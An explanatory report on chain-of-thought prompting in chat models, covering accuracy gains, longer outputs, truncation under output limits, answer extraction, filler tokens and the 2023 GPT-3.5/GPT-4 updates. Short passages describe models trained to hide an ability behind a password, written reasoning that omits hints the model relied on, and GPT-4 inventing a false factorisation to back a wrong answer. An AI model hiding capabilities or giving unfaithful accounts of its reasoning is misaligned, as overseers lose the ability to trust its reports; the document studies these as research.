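# Chain-of-thought prompting in chat models: accuracy gains, longer outputs and cut-off answers

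## What chain-of-thought prompting is and why answers get cut off

Chain-of-thought prompting means prompting a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In direct answering, the model gives only the answer. The user's chain-of-thought prompt may contain a few worked examples with their steps, or only an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named the technique and established it through experiments on existing models, without training them further.

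Writing out the steps often makes a model more accurate on problems that take several operations. It also makes responses longer, slower and more expensive, and a long response can hit a length limit before the answer appears. A tester who overlooks this will record a wrong answer when the model didn't give one.

### Written steps as working memory

A chat model is a language model trained to reply to messages. It reads and writes text in units called tokens, often words or parts of words, and writes them one at a time. For each new token, the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, computes which tokens are likely to come next, and adds one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) write this as a recursion in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. If x is the prompt and f is the function that takes a text and returns its next token, then f⁰(x) = x and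 fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)), where the dot means joining the new token to the end of the text.

A transformer, the type of network behind most chat models, computes each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. A long calculation may need more successive operations than the network has layers. Once the model writes down an intermediate result, that result goes back into the first layer when the model computes the next token, and the calculation can continue from there. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes this as a memory problem, in which the architecture has no changeable memory of its own and intermediate tokens supply one.

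Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute. If some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, a transformer that answers at once cannot simulate every finite-state machine (a simple device that reads symbols in order and updates its state after each). It can if it first writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little. These theorems apply to idealised transformers with well-chosen parameters, and a trained model may fall well short of what they show is possible.

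Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply large numbers with the steps written out, then overwrote single numbers in those steps. In one case they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model then wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471, as the altered digit implies, instead of the correct 59451. Keeping only the numbers and symbols in the steps did little harm to accuracy. But when the multiplier was 1, the model sometimes ignored the altered digit and copied the other number across. So the steps did serve as memory in this small, specially trained model, but it did not use every step it wrote. Chat models call for the same caution. *Reasoning Through Problems*, a teaching text from Aalto University, warns that a plausible written explanation may not faithfully describe what caused the answer.

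### One word problem, two prompts

In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model, a word problem about the total time Peyton spends on after-work activities from Monday to Friday. Monday's yoga takes an hour, and Tuesday's cooking class takes nine times as long. Wednesday's cheese tasting takes 30 minutes, Thursday's museum tour takes half as long as the cooking class, and Friday's errands take two hours.

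Answering directly, the model wrote one sentence of 15 tokens and gave the wrong answer, 12.5 hours. After "Let's think step by step", it went through the week day by day, added 1, 9, 0.5, 4.5 and 2, and gave the correct answer, 17 hours. That response took 258 tokens, about 17 times as many.

The increase in length that accompanies better accuracy is similar or larger over a whole test than on a single problem. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, gave GPT-4o a set of school mathematics problems with worked examples in the prompt. Direct answers averaged 1.1 tokens and 0.6 seconds, and 53.3% were correct. When the model wrote out its steps, responses averaged 205.1 tokens and 4.2 seconds, and 95.4% were correct.

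The steps only help if they come before the answer. If the model answers first, the explanation comes too late to affect the answer. Wei and colleagues tested this order as a control and found that it did about as well as a prompt with no reasoning. But when the answer comes last, it is the part of the response that a length limit is most likely to cut off.

### Output limits and truncation

An output limit is the maximum number of tokens that a model may write in one response. (A token budget covers a whole task, which may span many responses.) The user or tester usually sets the limit in the request. OpenAI's reasons for keeping responses short include cost and speed, since customers pay by the token and short responses arrive sooner. The software that runs the model enforces the limit by cutting off the response, even mid-sentence. This is called truncation, as opposed to a natural stop,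 where the response ends because the model has finished.

Services report whether a response ended naturally or was cut off. Anthropic's developer guide, *Stop reasons and fallback*, lists the values "end_turn" for a natural stop and "max_tokens" for truncation. A truncated response still counts as a successful request, so a program that checks only for errors will treat an incomplete solution as complete. Google's Gemini models return "MAX_TOKENS", sometimes with no text. *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a post on Google's developer forum, shows a request with a 100-token limit for which Gemini 2.5 Pro returned "MAX_TOKENS" and no text.

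If Han and colleagues had set a limit of 100 tokens, the step-by-step response would have stopped in the middle of Peyton's week, before reaching a total. The 15-token direct answer would have been complete. A response that gave the answer first and then explained it would have lost only the end of the explanation. Applying the same limit to every format therefore affects almost exclusively the one that puts its steps first.

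Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the size of the effect by giving the open model Qwen3-8B the same 1,319 school mathematics problems under a series of limits. The prompts and scoring rule stayed the same.

| Output limit (tokens) | Responses cut off | Scored correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
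| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Almost all of the change falls between 128 and 512 tokens, where typical solutions to these problems end. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens in a further run, the average response grew only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, and accuracy did not improve.

In the 256-token row, only 40.8% of responses finished, yet 51.55% scored as correct, so at least a tenth of all responses had reached the right answer before they were cut off. *GVS5H* (2026), a paper on coding, reports a larger gap between cut-off responses and missing answers. Qwen3.8-27B reached a 128,000-token limit in 150 of 500 runs, but only 35 of the 500 contained no code. Two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models never reached that limit on the same tasks.

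A higher token limit would not fix every truncated response. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) reports that 31 of 45,000 responses hit a limit of 65,536 tokens, and that 25 of those 31 ended in a loop, repeating the same text exactly.

### Scoring a cut-off response

Before anyone can mark a response, a program has to find the answer in it. This step, called answer extraction, can change scores even when no response is cut short by much. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of Qwen3-8B responses. Taking the last number in the response gave 90.37% correct, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up a number from the working.

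Truncation makes such errors more likely. If the response about Peyton's week stopped after Thursday, a last-number rule would extract 4.5 and mark it wrong. The score sheet would look the same as if the model had made an addition error.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a chain-of-thought prompt. The tester limits each output to 400 tokens and counts cut-off answers as wrong.

| Natural length of response | Responses | Correct with no limit | Correct with a 400-token limit |
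|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 150 tokens | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 151 to 250 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| 251 to 400 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Over 400 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 76 |

The limit cuts off 20 responses, but the score falls by only 14 points, because six of the 20 would have been wrong anyway. The truncation rate is 20%. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) defines this rate as the probability that a response's natural length exceeds the limit, and also builds a formula for accuracy under a limit.

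Leaving out the 20 cut-off responses gives a score of 76 out of 80, or 95%. This is too high because the long responses in this example, as often in practice, belong to the harder questions. If the 20 are instead counted as wrong, and the same model gets 78 right by direct answering, the tester will conclude that written steps do harm, even though they would have added 12 points with enough room to finish.

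Counting cut-off answers as wrong is nonetheless common. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, did so for 17 responses that used up 32,768 tokens without an answer, and cites earlier work that did the same. This rule suits tests of what a system delivers within a given limit, but it is a poor guide to whether the model could have solved the problem. To measure that, Verma recommends raising the limit on a trial sample until almost no answers are cut off and the score stops changing. A tester can also force an answer by asking the model to give one based on the reasoning it had written before reaching the limit.

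### What a model can do and what it does

GPT-4o-mini answered 12.5 hours under one prompt and 17 under another. Whether it "can" solve the problem depends on what "can" means. Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the notion of a capability had gone largely unexamined, even as testing for capabilities became its own field. In this report, a capability is something a model can do under some reasonable set-up, and behaviour is what it does under one particular set-up. Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between competence and performance, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies it to machines.

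Elicitation means drawing a capability out of a model through the choice of prompt, settings, tools and limits, whether a tester or a user does it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists chain-of-thought reasoning among the prompt techniques that the institute's testers should exhaust. Other methods include giving the model a command line or choosing the best of several responses. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

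A score well above guessing therefore shows that the model has the capability, provided that the answers were not in its training data, but a low score shows only that this set-up did not bring the capability out. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out hidden capabilities in models long after release. To study the problem, the researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. An output limit can hide an ability by accident. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats its results as a lower bound because a more elaborate set-up might have produced higher scores.

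### Reasoning models and the tests that recur

Since late 2024, developers have also trained models, called reasoning models, to write long reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Some, including the Qwen3 family, have a thinking mode with a reasoning passage and a non-thinking mode without one. OpenAI hides the reasoning text from users of its programming interface but bills for it and counts it towards the output limit, so a response can reach the limit before any visible text appears. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens in thinking mode, reasoning used all of them in every response, leaving none for an answer. The run still scored 8.4%, presumably because the extraction rule found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning.

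Five tests come up repeatedly in research on written reasoning:

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems with worked solutions, of which 1,319 form the test set.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics.
- AIME is an American invitational contest for strong high-school students, with 15 problems to a paper and a whole number from 0 to 999 as each answer.
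- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from law to medicine.
- GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web.

Easy and hard problems need very different numbers of tokens. *DiffAdapt* (2025) found that, under a generous limit, the longest responses of one small model, Qwen3-4B, ran to about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on the 2024 AIME. A limit that suits easy problems can therefore be too low for hard ones. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting a model's limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 truncated 93.3% of its responses on a group of tests that included AIME, and average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%.

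## The 2022 experiments that established the technique

Before 2022, people usually gave a language model a new task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, each a question followed by its answer. This method did poorly on arithmetic problems with several steps, and larger models often did little better. Wei and colleagues, at Google, added the working before each answer. In one of their examples, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The usual format gave only the answer, 11, while the new one first listed the five balls and the six in the cans, then added them. The prompt then asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples had no working, and 9, the correct answer, when they included it.

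### Eight worked examples

The team wrote eight examples by hand and used them for four of its five sets of mathematics problems. It tested the examples on five families of models, ranging from about 350 million to 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest model, Google's PaLM 540B, solved 17.9% of GSM8K problems when given ordinary examples and 56.9% when the examples included steps. The previous record was 55%, set by a GPT-3 model with extra training on such problems and a second model to check its solutions.

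| Model | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K, examples without steps | GSM8K, examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and colleagues concluded that the technique helps only at around 100 billion parameters, although it tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. They often repeated themselves or rambled and never gave an answer that the scoring program could read, so some of their low scores reflect missing answers rather than wrong ones.

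The effect also depended on the difficulty of the problem. On problems that need a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without reasoning steps, and adding them lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score from 90.9% to 88.8%.

The researchers also checked the reasoning behind 50 correct and 50 wrong answers from LaMDA 137B. At least 48 of the correct answers followed from valid steps. Of the wrong answers, 46% came from reasoning that was nearly right, with a calculation error or one missing step, and the rest came from serious misunderstandings. Passing PaLM 540B's equations to a calculator raised its GSM8K score only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so fixing arithmetic alone helped little.

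The wording of the examples made some difference. Three members of the team each wrote their own steps for the same eight questions, and LaMDA 137B scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, against 6.5% without steps. The gap was much wider on a toy task about coin flips, where the model scored 99.6% with one writer's steps and 71.4% with another's.

### One sentence instead of examples

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and put "Let's think step by step" after the question. The model replied in free-form text with no fixed place for the answer, so they prompted it a second time. The second prompt contained the question, the model's reasoning, and an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program then took the first number in the reply.

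Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The sentence helped more than eight solved examples without steps, which raised accuracy to only 33.8% and 15.6%, but less than eight examples with steps, which raised it to 93.0% and 48.7%. Later chat models gain much less from the sentence, since many write out steps anyway.

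The second prompt makes the model give its final answer, and its wording could determine whether reasoning appeared to help. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, direct answers scored 12.7% and answers after reasoning 54.8% when the closing phrase was tailored to the format. With the plain phrase "The answer is", they scored 54.3% and 52.3%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% presumably reflects replies in which the program found no yes or no. The phrase hardly mattered on GSM8K, where direct answers scored 10.4% with the tailored phrase and 12.5% with the plain one, and answers after reasoning scored 40.7% and 40.5%.

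### What the control conditions rule out

Writing out steps could raise scores for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. Wei and colleagues tested three such reasons by changing what came before or after the answer in their examples. The figures below are for LaMDA 137B. SVAMP and MAWPS are also sets of word problems, mostly easier than GSM8K.

| Format of the examples | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
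|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 43.2% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 30.7% | 43.6% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 57.9% |

One experiment tested whether the steps help only because they end in an equation the model can evaluate, by prompting for the equation alone. This gave nearly the same gain as the full steps on SVAMP and about half the gain on MAWPS, where a problem often translates directly into an equation. It gave no gain on GSM8K. One question described a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. Prompted for an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which uses minutes in place of points. (The left-hand side equals 9, which is by coincidence the correct answer.) When it wrote out the steps in sentences, it calculated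 5 points for the second period and a total of 9.

A longer response gives the model more computation before the answer, whatever the tokens are. To test whether this alone explained the gains, the researchers had the model write as many dots as the equation had characters. Accuracy was the same as or slightly lower than with direct answering on all three sets. Extra tokens alone therefore do not explain this model's gains, though the string of dots was much shorter than a written solution.

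Putting the reasoning steps after the answer tested whether they improve accuracy by helping the model recall relevant knowledge. The examples still contained all the reasoning, so they should have helped recall just as much. GSM8K accuracy was 6.1%, no better than with answers alone, so recall by itself does not explain the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

### Sequential computation

The theory of transformers implies that a single pass allows only a limited number of successive operations. If so, content and order should matter. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes this limit precise with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

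In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. With T written steps, a fixed-depth transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. Each written token can record the output of one gate for later tokens to use, so the number of layers doesn't limit the circuit's depth.

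Repeated squaring is an example of a serial problem. It involves squaring a number, then squaring the result and so on, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Each squaring apparently has to finish before the next can start. In experiments on such tasks, writing out the steps raised accuracy sharply, most of all in transformers with few layers.

The coin task of Wei and colleagues has a similar structure. The prompt lists people who flip or do not flip a coin and asks whether it still shows heads, which depends on whether the number of flips is odd. This problem, called parity, lies outside AC⁰. Examples with reasoning steps raised LaMDA 137B's accuracy from 49.0%, the level of guessing, to 99.6%. But these questions involved only two people, and a fixed-depth model can handle any problem of a fixed small size. The theorem is about how difficulty grows with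 length, so it cannot by itself explain why LaMDA failed with only two people.

Dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't carry a result back to the first layer as a written number does, so they don't add sequential steps. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that the fixed-precision transformers they studied compute only part of AC⁰ without such filler, but all of it with a polynomial amount. At a higher precision, filler extends this to TC⁰, a larger class that includes parity. In an experiment, two-layer transformers learned parity with filler but apparently not without it. Nothing in the architecture prevents a model from using dots, and LaMDA's failure to do so may only reflect its training or size.

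### Tampering with the steps

Reasoning can come before an answer without influencing it, if the answer was in effect already determined. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this at Anthropic, using a chat model with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 samples of reasoning, averaging four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice tests, and then altered the text.

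In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer at that point. The last column of the table is an index of how often, averaged over the cut points, that answer differed from the one the model gave after its full reasoning. An index of 0 means that cutting the reasoning never changed the answer.

| Test | Correct without steps | Correct with steps | Effect of cutting the steps |
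|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

On the algebra problems, the complete reasoning changed the model's initial answer more than 60% of the time, and the final two sentences mattered most. On school science, it did so less than 10% of the time. Forcing this model to answer from cut-off reasoning would therefore have reduced its accuracy a great deal in algebra but little in science. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, presumably because it made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

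The researchers also planted errors in the model's reasoning. One algebra question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67%, although the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. Across the eight tests, planted errors changed answers most often in algebra and logic, and the tests ranked in nearly the same order as when the reasoning was cut.

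Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, so the model was probably not relying on a code hidden in the phrasing. Replacing the reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest sample for the question, did not improve accuracy on any test and slightly lowered it on two. This control gave the same result as the 2022 version, with more tasks and many more dots.

On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model can often predict the answer without the reasoning steps and so depends on them less.

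### Filler and repeated questions in newer models

Other early tests of filler also found no benefit. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported none for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) warned against extending such results to larger models, because the results could not show whether filler failed to help because of the models' architecture or only because of their scale.

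The result changed with newer models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 907 fairly easy competition problems and made it answer immediately, without visible steps. Anthropic's interface lets a user write the beginning of the model's reply, so Greenblatt began it with "Answer:". The filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed after the problem.

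| What Claude Opus 4.5 received or wrote before answering | Correct |
|---|---|
| The problem once, no filler | 45.2% |
| A notice that filler would follow, but no filler | 45.8% |
| The problem and a count to 300 | 51.0% |
| The problem five times | 51.2% |
| The problem once, with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning | 90.6% |

A reader of the post suggested that the prompt might simply have signalled that accuracy mattered. The run with a notice but no filler is evidence against this, as is another run with filler but no notice, which scored 50.4%. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting. The gain was only six points, compared with 45 from written reasoning. On generated arithmetic problems, such as nested sums and products of six to eight numbers, ten copies of the problem raised the score from 46.8% to 59.8%.

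The earliest model in which Greenblatt found a measurable gain from repeating the problem was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing from repetition or filler, consistent with the results from 2022 and 2023. Filler could also lower accuracy in newer models. On the generated arithmetic, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% with neither method, 31.8% with a count to 100, and 68.3% with ten copies of the problem.

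*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found similar unevenness in 13 recent models. With a count to 100 as filler, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on multi-step arithmetic and 10 points on four-digit multiplication. Qwen3-235B gained on neither, although other filler helped it with multiplication. With lists of animals or fruits as filler, Qwen3.5-397B fell from about 90% to nearly zero on multiplication because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote long responses. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the arithmetic with neither filler nor reasoning, so written steps could hardly improve its score on such problems.

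Repeating the question has a simpler rationale. Each token can draw only on what came before it, so the model processes the start of a problem without information from the end. In a second copy, every token can draw on the whole of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared single and repeated prompts on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models that were asked not to reason. Repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. It made little or no difference when reasoning was switched on. The extra text is in the prompt, so the model can process it in parallel. Responses get no longer and are no more likely to hit an output limit.

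Some results don't fit the view that this ability arrived with newer and larger models. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating the question had no effect on three sets of factual and reading questions, which may require little calculation. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler improved scores by up to 12.4 percentage points on MMLU and school science questions in open models far smaller than Claude Opus 4.5. The smaller of these models tended to gain most.

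### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internal states of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they processed filler. One task asked for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. On another, which required solving a chain of equations, filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy, from 31.1% to 61.0%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the problem.

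The researchers could follow the calculation by translating the internal states at each position into the nearest words and numbers. In the atomic-number task, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared, but their sum did not.

To check that the model used these values, they copied the internal states at the filler positions from one problem into another. For sums with one looked-up fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, the answer to the problem the states came from rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore carry part of the calculation, at least in these tasks. In one multiplication set-up with Qwen3-235B, however, Baherwani and colleagues found that the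 gain survived even when they blocked the filler positions from drawing on the question, so some of the benefit must come from something else.

When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working for the equations, each intermediate value appeared internally just before the model wrote it down. With filler, the values appeared in the same order across the layers as in an ordinary single pass, but spread over more positions. This matches the theoretical distinction between wider and deeper computation and helps explain why filler recovers so little of the benefit of written steps.

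Written steps that help a model may not faithfully describe how it reached its answer. The planted errors show that steps can determine an answer, and the filler results show that a model can also calculate without writing anything meaningful. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt often mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that omitting a hint does not prove that the rest of the reasoning had no effect. One of its tests replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. A changed answer shows that the model depended on the text, but not that the text fully describes the process. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in 2023, because they could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning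 and compare it with what the model wrote. The evidence supports treating written steps as a partial record of the model's reasoning, more informative on problems that the model cannot solve without them.

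## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023: the same prompt before and after an update

Wei and colleagues kept each model fixed and changed the prompt. When developers build on a commercial chat service, their prompt often stays the same while the company replaces the model. In June 2023, OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that requests for "gpt-4" would go to a new version from 27 June. Developers could keep using the March version by requesting "gpt-4-0314".

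Both versions of each model stayed available, so Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) could give them the same questions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, with the randomness of the output set low. They found that asking for written steps stopped working on GPT-4 and started working on GPT-3.5. The first version of the paper, from July 2023, drew an objection to its choice of test questions, and they later revised it with a broader test. The results below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

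### Prime numbers

The test used 500 primes and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. One prompt contained a question, such as "Is 17077 a prime number?", and an instruction to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". The other prompt was a request for the answer alone.

| Version | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought prompt | Difference (points) |
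|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 |

(These are the figures in the paper's table. Its prose gives a loss of 0.1 points for GPT-4 in June and a gain of 6.3 for GPT-3.5 in March.)

The length of GPT-4's responses explains much of the change. With the chain-of-thought prompt, they averaged 638.3 characters in March and 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". In March, the model tested whether 17077 is prime by checking whether it was even, estimating its square root and listing the primes below that, since a composite number always has a prime divisor no larger than its square root. It correctly concluded that 17077 is prime, but in June it wrote no steps and answered no.

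Between the two versions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 32.9 points with the chain-of-thought prompt and by 8.6 points with direct answering. The benefit of the chain-of-thought prompt over direct answering therefore shrank by 24.3 points.

### Happy numbers

Chen and colleagues added a second arithmetic task, which has more than two possible answers. Each of its 500 questions asked how many happy numbers lie in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 3910 leads to 91, 82, 68, 100 and then 1.

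| Version | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought prompt | Difference (points) | Average length with the prompt (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 27.0% | 83.6% | +56.6 | 2,163.5 |
| GPT-4, June | 32.0% | 35.2% | +3.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 32.2% | 30.6% | −1.6 | 1,494.9 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 27.6% | 48.2% | +20.6 | 2,519.7 |

GPT-4's March version worked through the numbers in the interval from 3904 to 3912 and correctly found two happy ones, 3907 and 3910. The June version wrote only the number 1. It gave that answer to about three quarters of all the questions and scored near 35%, because about a third of the intervals contain exactly one happy number. The June version did slightly better than the March version in direct answering, so the missing steps account for its entire drop in accuracy.

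Unlike GPT-4, GPT-3.5 wrote much longer reasoning in its June version and gained more than 20 points from it, but some responses reached the maximum length before giving an answer. About 16% of the June responses contained no answer, compared with about 4% in March, and all of them counted as wrong. With enough room to finish, the June version would therefore have scored between 48% and about 64%. GPT-4's March version also gave no answer to about 10% of the questions, which is more than half of its errors.

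### Answering first and reasoning afterwards

The March version of GPT-3.5 gained nothing from the chain-of-thought prompt on either task, although it did write out steps. On the prime questions, it tended to write them after its answer. Its response about 17077 opened with "[No]", then went through the divisions and ended by saying that 17077 is a prime number. The bracketed "[No]" counted as the answer, so the response was marked wrong. The June version put its steps first and ended with "[Yes]".

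Wei and colleagues had put the answer first on purpose, as a control. Here the prompt asked for the steps first, but the model gave the answer first. A tester who checked only response length would have missed the change, because GPT-3.5's responses to the prime questions grew by just 22% between March and June.

Yes-or-no questions seem to lead models to answer first and explain afterwards. The 500 primes came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on them and on 1,000 other yes-or-no questions. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, GPT-3.5 began 98.4% of its responses with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-4 began 95.7% that way. The models often then invented support for a wrong answer. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately whether 13 divides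 9677, it correctly said no.

Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" and read the responses by hand. GPT-3.5 got 2 of the 500 primes wrong, and GPT-4 got 37 wrong. They published in May 2023, before OpenAI's first update, so their GPT-3.5 was presumably the March version. In the first version of Chen and colleagues' study, that model scored 7.4% on the same primes, compared with 99.6% in Zhang and colleagues' test. Two differences probably explain most of the gap. Chen and colleagues asked for "[Yes]" or "[No]", which may have led the model to give its answer first, and Zhang and colleagues judged each response by its conclusion, wherever that appeared.

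Putting the answer before the reasoning does not always lower accuracy. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system specially trained to choose between statements in an image-understanding contest. Requiring the answer first changed 39 of its 500 choices, correcting 29 errors and introducing eight. The researchers suspected that reasoning about a wrong option could lead the model to choose it. In another model they tested, 3.2% of the reasoning-first responses ended before giving an answer, while none of the answer-first responses did. Excluding the unfinished responses barely narrowed the gap between the two orders. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found the more usual result on a reasoning puzzle, where a prompt that had helped no longer did once the instructions also asked for the conclusion first.

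### A test that contained only primes

The July 2023 version of the study used the 500 primes and no composites. GPT-4's accuracy with the chain-of-thought prompt fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that the model had got worse. Some users already suspected OpenAI of weakening GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied.

Using only primes suited Zhang and colleagues' study of false justifications, because a model that wrongly calls a prime composite tends to support the claim with a factorisation that is easy to check. But a set of only primes can't measure how well a model tells primes from composites, because a model that calls every number prime will score 100%.

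Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and ran the missing half of the test, using 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's March version called almost all of them prime, while its June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and mostly guessed, and that the update had changed only which answer each model tended to guess.

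Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the written steps. For 19997, the March version of GPT-4 listed the primes from 3 to 139, wrote that none of them divides 19997, and answered that the number is prime, but it did not carry out any of the divisions. They would have accepted a remainder for each divisor as clear evidence of reasoning, and they acknowledged that some cases are borderline.

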